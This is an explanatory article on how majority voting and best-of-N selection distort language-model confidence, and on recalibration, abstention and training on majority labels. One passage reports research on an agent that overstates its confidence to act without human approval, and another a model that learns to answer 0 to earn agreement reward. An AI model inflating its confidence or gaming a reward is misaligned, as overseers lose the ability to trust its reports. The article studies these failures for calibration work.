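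## How choosing an answer changes its calibration, and how to recalibrate

A voting system returns the answer with the most votes, which may be right more or less often than a random sample. The winning answer's vote share is also higher, on average, than the probability the model gives to that answer. A confidence score that is calibrated for single samples can therefore be badly miscalibrated for the answers users see.

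### Three probabilities for the same question

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 30% of the time, and a system draws five samples. Three different numbers could pass for the chance that the model gets this question right:

- A random sample is right with probability 30%.
- The majority answer is right with probability 16.3%.
- At least one of the five samples is right with probability 83.2%.

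If the model is correct 60% of the time instead, the majority answer is right 68.3% of the time, and at least one sample is right 99.0% of the time. A user who receives the majority answer needs to know how often majority answers are right. The chance that at least one sample is right matters only if the system can check its answers.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two targets that a confidence score can aim at. Response calibration compares the score with the correctness of one particular answer, which is either 1 or 0. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, μ, which is the fraction of correct answers the model would give if it answered the question endlessly. They measure both with the Brier score and prove that:

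average response error = capability error + average of μ × (1 − μ)

For a question with μ = 0.6, a confidence of 0.6 has no capability error. Its squared error is still 0.16 when a single answer is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. This error comes from the randomness of sampling, and no score that depends only on the question can remove it.

The name "capability" is slightly misleading, because μ is the chance that a random sample is right, not the chance that the model can find the answer at all. But μ is enough to calculate the chance that at least one of several samples is right. When Yang and colleagues predicted the chance that Qwen3-8B would solve each MATH-500 problem at least once in 64 attempts, the grade of a single answer was a poor substitute for μ. Predictions from that grade had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for predictions from a probe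 trained to estimate μ.

The accuracy of a vote depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on μ, so even a perfect estimate of μ is not enough to determine it. The vote share is not an estimate of μ either, although Yang and colleagues include it among their candidate estimators. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten has a vote share of about 0.9 and a μ of at most 0.1.

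### Why the winning share is too high

Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers, so each has a probability of 0.5. With five samples, the vote splits 5 to 0 in 2 of 32 equally likely cases, 4 to 1 in 10 and 3 to 2 in 20. The average winning share is:

1.0 × 2/32 + 0.8 × 10/32 + 0.6 × 20/32 = 0.69

The model gives the winning answer a probability of only 0.5, so its share of the samples is 19 points too high on average. With 10 samples the average winning share is 0.62, with 40 it is 0.56 and with 100 it is 0.54. The excess over 0.5 is roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

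Each answer's share is an unbiased estimate if the observer names the answer before sampling. "Yes" and "no" each get half the votes on average. The bias appears because the system always reports the larger share, which is usually above half by chance.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. If a company estimates the value of several projects without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project will on average turn out to be worth less than its estimate. The effect is also called the winner's curse, which *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) classifies as a case of regression to the mean.

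Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect. It assumes that true values and measurement errors both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations s and e, and that the errors are independent. Then:

average overstatement = e² ÷ √(s² + e²) × κ

The factor κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If true values have a standard deviation of 3 points and errors have one of 4, the best of four candidates looks 3.3 points better than it is, on average, and the best of sixteen looks 5.7 points better. Vote shares don't meet these assumptions exactly because they add up to 1, but the same factors affect the bias, which grows when the shares are noisy and when the leading answers are close.

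Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on new questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) corrects the winner's inflated estimate by building ranges of plausible values for all candidates at once and then reading off the winner's range. The correction is large when several candidates are close and almost disappears when one is far ahead. A simpler method for a voting system is to choose the answer with one batch of samples and measure its share in a second.

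Correcting the winner's score does not improve the choice. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulates two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The correction made the winner's score more realistic, but it was still hard to tell which model was better.

### When the single-sample accuracy misleads

The inflated share is only part of the problem. To show the rest, the table compares the earlier set of yes-or-no questions with a model that is right 60% of the time on every question, using five samples per question for both. In the earlier set, each sample is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half.

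| | Half at 90%, half at 30% | All at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample is right | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Voted answer is right | 57.7% | 68.3% |
| Average winning share | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| Average probability the model gives the winner | 76.4% | 53.7% |

A confidence of 0.60 matches the average accuracy of single samples in both columns. For voted answers, it is 2.3 points too high in the mixture and 8.3 points too low when single-sample accuracy is 60% on every question. Average single-sample accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the confidence will be too high or too low after voting.

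In the mixture, the winning share overstates the chance of being right by 24.7 points. The optimizer's curse, which is the difference between the winner's share and the probability the model gives the winner, accounts for 6.0 of those points. The other 18.7 arise because the wrong answer usually wins on the questions with 30% accuracy, where the model gives it a probability of 0.7. More samples remove the optimizer's curse but widen the total gap, because the average share falls only to 80% while the accuracy of the vote falls to 50%.

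When each sample has a 60% chance of being right on every question, the average winning share is within two points of the vote's accuracy, but only because two errors happen to cancel. Measuring the winner's share on a second batch of samples would remove the upward bias, known as the optimizer's curse, but would leave an average confidence of 53.7% for answers that are right 68.3% of the time. Removing the bias can therefore make calibration worse. The system needs an estimate of how often answers with a given share are right.

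The next table gives that figure for both cases.

| Vote | Share | Right, half at 90% and half at 30% | Right, all at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 78% | 88% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 50% | 77% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 39% | 60% |

### Choosing the sample with the highest confidence

Some systems use best-of-N, which gives each of N samples a confidence score and returns the sample with the highest one. Reporting that score has the same fault as reporting the winning share, because a sample can score highest either because it is more likely to be correct or because its score is too high by chance.

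Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a scorer gives each sampled answer either 0.8 or a lower score. On easy questions, 80% of samples score 0.8, and 90% of those are right. On hard questions, 20% of samples score 0.8, and 40% of those are right. Among all samples that score 0.8, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% are right, so the score is calibrated.

Now the system draws five samples per question and returns one with a score of 0.8 if there is any. Almost all easy questions have such a sample, and so do 67% of hard questions, although a single sample on a hard question gets that score only 20% of the time. Hard questions therefore supply 40% of the returned answers with a score of 0.8, up from 20%, and accuracy at that score falls from 80% to 70%. With 32 samples it falls to 65%. The scorer has not changed, and a single randomly drawn sample with a score of 0.8 is still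 correct 80% of the time.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, prove a general version of this result. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Questions differ in how easy they are. For a question of given easiness, the candidates and their scores are independent draws from the same distribution.
2. No two candidates have exactly the same score.
3. Among answers with the same score, those to easier questions are right at least as often as those to harder questions.
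4. Answers to easier questions tend to get higher scores.

The theorem then states that the accuracy of chosen answers with a given score cannot rise as N grows. If a fraction s of single answers with score s are right, then at most a fraction s of chosen answers with that score are right. The proof uses the fact that when an answer wins with a score of s, the other N − 1 candidates all scored below s, which is more likely on a hard question.

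The third assumption is the most open to doubt. Zhuang and colleagues tested it indirectly, using the average score of the losing candidates as a sign of how easy a question was. Among answers that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy was 75.6% on the hardest third of this scale, 93.4% in the middle and 98.3% on the easiest. They say this fits the assumption but does not establish it.

Their experiments mostly used arithmetic and reasoning problems, with one model writing the answers and another scoring them. With their own 9-billion-parameter model as the scorer, 92% of single answers with a score between 0.8 and 0.9 were right. When the system returned the highest-scoring of 32 answers, only 78% of the returned answers in that range were right. Even after the scores were calibrated on single answers, the scores of answers chosen from 16 candidates were overconfident for 111 of 113 pairs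 of an answering model and a scoring model. The paper is a preprint from a company that develops such models, with university co-authors.

The theorem concerns the scores of individual samples, so it does not settle what happens to vote shares. The example in which every question is at 60% shows that a vote can also make answers more reliable than their single-sample confidence suggests. Best-of-N does not guarantee more reliable answers either. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell as N increased.

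A score can also be too high because a reward encourages high numbers. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that states a confidence before it acts. A Brier penalty of weight w_C discourages wrong numbers, but the agent also earns a reward of weight w_A if it may act without human approval, which it gets more often when its stated confidence is high. If the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, the report with the highest expected reward is:

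stated confidence = true probability + w_A ÷ (2 × w_C)

When w_A is a fifth of w_C, an agent with a true success rate of 0.6 does best by stating 0.7. Lovén and colleagues report that a best-of-N experiment with 540 configurations confirmed their predictions. Ranking samples by stated confidence creates a similar pressure to overstate, because the system returns the samples with the highest stated confidence whether or not it is justified.

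### Recalibrating on the chosen answers

Recalibration learns from known answers what a confidence score means in practice. For a voting system, it works as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the questions users will ask.
2. Run the complete system on each one, with the same model, prompt, temperature, number of samples, grouping rule and voting rule as in real use.
3. Record the chosen answer's vote share and whether that answer is right.
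4. Fit a function that turns the share into the fraction of chosen answers that are right.
5. Test the function on other questions with known answers.

All sampled answers to a question must go in the same set, either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise, the recalibration function is tested on questions that were also used to fit it.

The settings in step 2 matter because answers with the same share of the votes can be right at different rates under different settings. In the mixture of questions at 90% and 30%, a unanimous vote is right 69% of the time with three samples, 78% with five and 93% with ten. A function fitted with ten samples per question would be 15 points too confident about unanimous votes among five. Changing the temperature or grouping rule also alters the shares, even when the same answer wins.

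Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

new confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

The score can be the vote share itself, but many researchers use the log-odds of the confidence, ln(c ÷ (1 − c)). *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses log-odds for a group of questions with a median confidence of 0.999, and finds a = 0.25 and b = −0.45. This curve turns 0.999 into 0.78 and 0.9 into 0.52. A unanimous vote share of 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so the user has to cap the share or use the share itself as the score.

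Isotonic regression does not assume a curve. It looks for the function f with the smallest squared error on the labelled answers, under the single condition that f never decreases. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) writes this as:

smallest value of: sum over answers of (f(confidence) − correctness)²

The software starts with the accuracy at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels when the higher level has the lower accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 winners with a share of 0.6 are right, 44 of 100 with a share of 0.8, and 160 of 200 with a share of 1.0. The accuracies are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.80. Since 0.44 is lower than 0.50, the software merges the first two levels, which together have 94 right answers out of 200. Winners with a share of 0.6 or 0.8 then get a confidence of 0.47, and unanimous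 winners get 0.80.

With plenty of labelled questions from the 90% and 30% mixture, isotonic regression would give nearly the correct values of 0.39, 0.50 and 0.78. The best logistic curve gives 0.35, 0.56 and 0.75. Its average is right, but its shape does not fit, so it is six points too high for a 4 to 1 vote. With few labelled questions, the logistic curve can be more accurate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as more powerful but more likely to overfit, that is, to fit chance patterns in the labelled data. For example, if 17 of 20 unanimous answers are right, it returns 0.85, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.97.

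Huang and colleagues applied both methods to the winning vote share in their study of agent panels, and also note that isotonic regression varies more. Most other tests use different confidence scores, but they suggest how much data is enough. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 50 labelled answers substantially improved the calibration of token probabilities on mathematics, and isotonic regression often reduced the error most. Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to two kinds of confidence, with three models and seven sets of questions. It lowered the capability error in 41 of the 42 combinations.

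Some of those improvements were very large but uninteresting. On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, the error of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence fell from 0.467 to 0.027. A small model rarely answers these questions correctly, so the function probably learned to return a low number almost every time.

For best-of-N, Zhuang and colleagues fit the function to the chosen answers. Besides the winning score, they give it the number of candidates and the candidates' average score, which indicates how easy the question is. A logistic model combines these inputs, and isotonic regression adjusts its output. Calibrating on single answers had left best-of-N overconfident by an average of 0.8 to 14.6 points, depending on the setting. With the new method, the average gap ranged from 1.2 points of underconfidence to 0.3 points of overconfidence. When they applied the functions to new sets of questions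 without refitting, overconfidence returned, reaching up to 6.1 points.

### What recalibration cannot separate

Suppose 400 of a system's answers are unanimous and 340 of them are right. Recalibration lowers their confidence from 1.00 to 0.85. That number is accurate for the group, but all 400 answers get it, including the 60 where the model repeated the same error in every sample. A user who reads 0.85 can expect about 15 mistakes in a hundred but can't tell which answers are wrong.

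Recalibrating with a function of the share cannot add information that the share lacks, because the function must give the same output to answers with the same share. A logistic curve that rises with the share keeps all answers in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties, but it never reverses the order of two answers.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) shows how much the two kinds of improvement can differ. It recalibrated the confidence scores of 23,391 individual answers that a gpt-oss model gave to mathematics problems. The table compares the original scores with those recalibrated by isotonic regression.

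| Measure | Original | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.278 | 0.008 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.302 | 0.208 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell almost to zero, while the ranking of right and wrong answers stayed the same. The paper cautions that this drop is partly mechanical, because isotonic regression directly matches confidence to accuracy. It therefore gives more weight to the Brier score.

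Telling the 60 wrong answers from the 340 right ones requires another source of information. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with Qwen3-14B on questions from TriviaQA. Their baseline score was P(True). They trained an add-on to the model on 8,000 graded answers to learn, from the text of each question and answer, which answers tended to be wrong. As a control, they used the same 8,000 grades to fit a logistic curve to the original score.

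The control left the AUROC unchanged at 0.779, while the trained add-on raised it to 0.852. The extra grades therefore helped only a method that could use more than the original number. The test used greedily decoded answers, so it is unclear how much such an add-on would help after a vote.

A system could also ask the model how confident it is after the vote. Kadavath and colleagues came close to this when they showed a model five of its own samples before it judged one of them. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state a confidence before they reason and another afterwards. On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence of its 7-billion-parameter model rose by an average of about five points when the answer was correct. Neither experiment involves a vote, and no study discussed in this section measures the confidence a model states before a vote and again after learning the result. It is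 therefore unclear whether seeing a majority would make a model better calibrated or just more certain.

### Declining to answer

Confidence is most useful when a system can act on it, for instance by saying "I don't know". Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule with a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention scores zero. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is:

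p × (1 − τ) − (1 − p) × τ = p − τ

The system should therefore answer when p is above τ. With τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a mistake scores −0.85, so one mistake cancels more than five right answers. The rule works only if p is calibrated for the answers the system would return.

In the mixture of questions at 90% and 30%, a system that answers only after a unanimous vote answers 38% of the questions and gets 22% of those wrong, compared with 42% wrong when it answers every question. Agreement is therefore a useful filter here, but using the unanimous vote's share of 1.0 as the confidence would imply no errors. Recalibration lowers that confidence to 0.78, so a system with a threshold of 0.85 would never answer.

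The tests of reworded financial questions showed that simple filters also help with real models. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, answers with a recalibrated confidence of at least 0.7 were right 91% of the time but made up only 14% of the total.

A threshold that is safe for single answers may not be safe for chosen ones. Zhuang and colleagues used an exact binomial test on labelled answers to look for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. To pass with 95% confidence, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers with no mistakes, or more if there are some mistakes. When they set the thresholds on single answers and then applied them to the best of 16, the error rate was above 5% for 44 of 67 pairs of an answering and a scoring model. When they set the thresholds on chosen answers, it was above 5% for none of the pairs. However, in some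 of the paper's other tests, these safer thresholds accepted no answers from part of the system.

Conformal methods offer a different guarantee. They choose a threshold from n labelled questions and promise that, for a new question, the chance of the system giving a wrong answer is at most α. One version takes the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(wrong answers given on the labelled questions + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

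With 499 labelled questions and α = 0.05, the system may give at most 24 wrong answers on them, because (24 + 1)/(499 + 1) = 0.05. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new question could have been any of the labelled ones. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model produces its answers, so the system can vote first as long as it follows the same procedure on the labelled questions.

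Users can easily misread the guarantee. Terven and colleagues point out that it limits the chance that the system answers and is wrong, not the error rate among the answers it gives. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong meets a 5% limit, even though a quarter of its answers are wrong. The thresholds of Zhuang and colleagues limit the error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate that matters to someone reading them.

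Both kinds of guarantee fail if new questions differ from the labelled ones. Terven and colleagues tested this by calibrating on 500 TriviaQA questions and applying the result, without refitting, to Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table averages results over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85. "Wrong" is the percentage of the given answers that were wrong, and a score above zero means answering was better than always abstaining.

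| Filter | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: score | Natural Questions: answered | Natural Questions: wrong | Natural Questions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), original | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained add-on, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

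On TriviaQA, recalibration turned a harmful filter into a mildly useful one. The trained add-on answered more questions than the recalibrated filter and made fewer mistakes. On Natural Questions, all three filters did worse than a system that never answers. At the threshold of 0.65, the recalibrated P(True) filter let through only answers with a confidence above 65%, so at most 35% of them should have been wrong, but 63.2% were.

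The true error rates are probably somewhat lower, because the grading counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference text. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 outputs, with suggestions from ChatGPT, and found 40 correct answers that the automatic grading had marked as wrong. After these corrections, the add-on's score on Natural Questions was −0.004, with an interval from −0.015 to +0.006. The add-on may therefore be about as good as never answering, but the review covered too few answers to show that it is better.

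## Training a model on its own majority answers

Recalibration changes only the number attached to an answer, but a vote can also change the model. When nobody knows the correct answers, the majority answers can serve as training labels. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each one and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. The reward for a mathematics problem normally requires an answer key. Here it comes from the vote:

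1. The model answers an unlabelled question 64 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. The system keeps 32 of the samples and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the rewarded samples more likely.
5. The updated model answers the questions again, and new votes set new labels.

The update compares each reward with the average reward for the same question. If 24 of 32 samples match the label, the average is 0.75, so the update favours each matching sample by 0.25 and penalises each other sample by 0.75. If all 32 match, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question, whether the label is right or wrong.

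### Gains on unlabelled questions

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of single samples that were correct before and after training. AMC is another mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
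| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on mathematics were large, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests it had not trained on. It did almost as well on MATH-500 as when it trained on the correct answers. Gains on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions were small, and one model got slightly worse.

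Some of the improvement probably had little to do with better reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of middle difficulty, the opposite of what we would expect if ability was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. Training shortened them to an average of 624, so the model may have learned to finish its answers and stop.

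Training also provides the benefit of a vote with fewer tokens. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) compared single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a vote among 16 samples from the untrained model. On MATH-500, the trained model's single answers were right 73.0% of the time and the vote was right 65.0% of the time. The vote used about 37 times as many tokens as a single answer.

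### How training strengthens a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and scattered other answers in the remaining 30%. A vote among 64 samples picks the wrong answer about 83% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the effect of the reward. If the label has probability p, then after a full round of training:

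new p = k × p ÷ (k × p + 1 − p)

The factor k is greater than 1, and larger when training lets the model move further from its previous version. A real update moves the model only part of the way. The next table uses an invented value, k = 2, and assumes the first vote picks the wrong answer.

| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Chance that 64 samples include a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
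| 0 | 40% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 91% | 4% | 94% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.3% | 17% |

After one round of training, the majority vote picks the wrong answer more than 99.9% of the time. After eight rounds, the wrong answer's vote share is about 0.99, although the model has received no new evidence for it. A system that declined to answer when the vote share was below 0.7 would have declined before training but given the wrong answer after two rounds.

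The first vote matters a great deal in this example. In the 17% of cases where it picks the correct answer, one round of training raises that answer's probability to 46% and lowers the wrong answer's to 31%, so further training would usually strengthen the correct answer.

He and colleagues prove that the label's probability converges to 1 if the label never changes and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. These results alone would imply that the trained model can be no more accurate than the original model's votes, but Zuo and colleagues found that on AMC, single samples from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate than a vote among 16 samples from the original.

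This is probably because training on one question also affects others. He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training went from wrong to right. Improvement was rarer on the trained problem itself. In separate training runs on 25 individual problems, the greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only three, and the model became more confident in its original answer on the other 22. Both experiments rewarded confident token predictions instead of majority answers, so they are indirect evidence about voting.

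A model can also learn to give the same answer consistently without answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with majority rewards. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All samples agreed, so they all received the full reward. Training probably did more than strengthen an existing mistake, because 0 is unlikely to have been the model's most common answer to either question at the start.

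### How often the majority label is wrong

Liao and colleagues found that majority labels were wrong much more often on harder problems. Their results imply that a majority vote among 16 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was wrong on 35% of problems in MATH-500, 51% in AMC and 81% in AIME 2024. With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zuo and colleagues found that 63% of the first labels on AIME were wrong.

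The 7B model nevertheless improved greatly on AIME. Zuo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the accuracy of the labels from that of the rewards. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and ten samples give 12 three times, 15 once and six different wrong answers. The label is 12, which is wrong. But the six other wrong answers get a reward of 0, as they would with the correct label, so six of the ten rewards are right. On AIME, 37% of the first labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of its answers.

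This figure makes the training signal look better than it is. In the example, the four wrong rewards determine what the model learns, since the only answer it learns to repeat is 12 and the update makes 15 less likely. High reward accuracy means that training discourages most scattered mistakes, but the model may still not be moving towards correct answers.

Drawing more samples corrects only some of the wrong labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of error for questions with two possible answers. The mode may be wrong, or the vote may miss the mode because there are too few samples. If V is the chance that the vote misses the mode, then:

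- P(label wrong) = V if the mode is correct
- P(label wrong) = 1 − V if the mode is wrong

More samples make V smaller. A wrong label therefore becomes less likely when the mode is correct and more likely when the mode is wrong, as in Condorcet's theorem.

The researchers' own training method makes more cautious updates when the samples are divided. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. It addresses only the error from having too few samples, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The researchers conclude that identifying a wrong mode generally requires outside information.

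### When correct answers disappear

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through the training of three open models with three to seven billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems that each model newly learned to solve and the percentage on which its accuracy dropped.

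| Model | Newly learned | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% |

These columns are not symmetrical, because a problem counts as newly learned only if the model could not solve it before, so the table omits gains on problems it already solved some of the time. The Llama figure also needs careful reading. The model's reported accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which is possible only if most of the drops were fairly small or if the table and the reported accuracy reflect different points in training. Training did little damage to Qwen3-4B, probably because it already solved about three-quarters of the problems reliably.

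Lin and colleagues then looked at the problems that Llama had degraded on or always got wrong by the end of training. Early in training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the last third, it won almost none. The share of samples with the correct answer fell from 41.1% to 3.3%, apparently on the same problems. This decline is expected, since the researchers selected the problems partly because accuracy on them fell, but its timing is new information. Llama lost the correct answers during the first third of training on MATH-500, and sooner on the harder AIME problems. It rarely recovered on problems where it had degraded.

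A system can watch for this stage without an answer key by measuring how often the majority answer to a question changes from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues call this the flip rate. It was high while several answers competed and fell once one took over, before accuracy visibly dropped. But it also falls when a correct answer takes over, so a drop shows only that the labels are settling.

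### What training does to calibration

Average accuracy can rise while agreement stops being useful as a warning. Suppose a model's mode is correct on 70 of 100 questions, where it has a probability of 60%. On the other 30, a wrong answer has a probability of 50% and the correct one 20%. If training makes the model repeat its original mode every time, and nothing carries over between questions, votes with very many samples change as follows:

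| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is right | 48% | 70% |
| Voted answer is right | 70% | 70% |
| Average winning share | 57% | 100% |
| AUROC of the share | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The accuracy of single answers rises by 22 points because the model now gives in one sample the answer that previously took a vote. But the winning share no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration could have used the difference between shares of 0.6 and 0.5 before training, but afterwards it can only give every answer the same confidence of 0.7.

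This example is an inference from how the reward works, and real training does not go as far, but measurements support part of it. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, once with voted labels and once with correct ones. The majority's share of the samples rose much faster with voted labels, but accuracy did not rise to match. He et al. saw a similar split when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on three competition sets at first matched or exceeded the accuracy from training with correct answers, but later it fell while the reward kept rising.

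However, more agreement can improve calibration if the winning share starts out below the accuracy. On AIME, Zuo and colleagues' 7B model began with an average winning share of about 17%, while 37% of its majority answers were right. The share was about 20 points too low, so some increase would have brought it closer to the accuracy. During training, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, so an average share well above 50% would have been too high.

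Overconfidence can also arise without voting. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning with correct labels harms calibration, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it raised the probability of both correct and incorrect responses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers the explanation that, without a term in the training objective that preserves variety, a model can earn the highest reward by putting all its probability on one correct response.

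The closest measurements of calibration before and after training on votes are of stated confidence. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for matching the majority answer and, separately, for stating a confidence close to a target, with a Brier penalty for the difference. They compared two targets. One was 1 if an answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise. The other was the share of samples that gave the same answer. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require several facts.

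| Test | Before training | Target 1 or 0 | Target is the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 62.8%, ECE 0.338 | 72.5%, ECE 0.249 | 80.6%, ECE 0.168 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7%, ECE 0.753 | 31.3%, ECE 0.450 | 30.8%, ECE 0.120 |
| Natural Questions | 9.6%, ECE 0.873 | 15.5%, ECE 0.751 | 14.8%, ECE 0.190 |
| HotpotQA | 12.8%, ECE 0.822 | 14.0%, ECE 0.847 | 15.3%, ECE 0.330 |

When the target was 1 or 0, the calibration error fell on three of the four tests but stayed very high on factual questions. The original model was so overconfident that it had much room to improve. Using each answer's share of the samples as the target worked far better, because an answer with 30% of the samples then got a confidence of about 0.3 even if it won the vote.

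These results do not settle how ordinary vote training affects the calibration of the vote share. The models were also trained to state their confidence, and the calibration error was measured on that stated confidence. No study in this section reports the vote share's calibration error before and after training.

It is also unclear whether a recalibration function fitted before such training would still work afterwards. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested a similar case, models trained on their own outputs without voting. After five rounds of standard training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.090 with a temperature correction fitted before training, and 0.089 with one refitted on labelled data. When half the training data came from a reference set instead, the old correction gave an error of 0.192 and the refitted one 0.078. A user who changes the model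 should therefore test the correction again.

### Stopping early and protecting minority answers

Training on majority answers makes most sense when those answers are correct on most questions and training stops before the harm from the wrong ones spreads. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the method should help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single sample in every round. That advantage shrinks as the samples come to agree.

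Choosing when to stop is difficult because the reward keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall. He et al. varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings, but nearly all their runs on the large problem set eventually got worse. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. Accuracy on a small labelled test set would be a more direct signal of when to stop than the reward.

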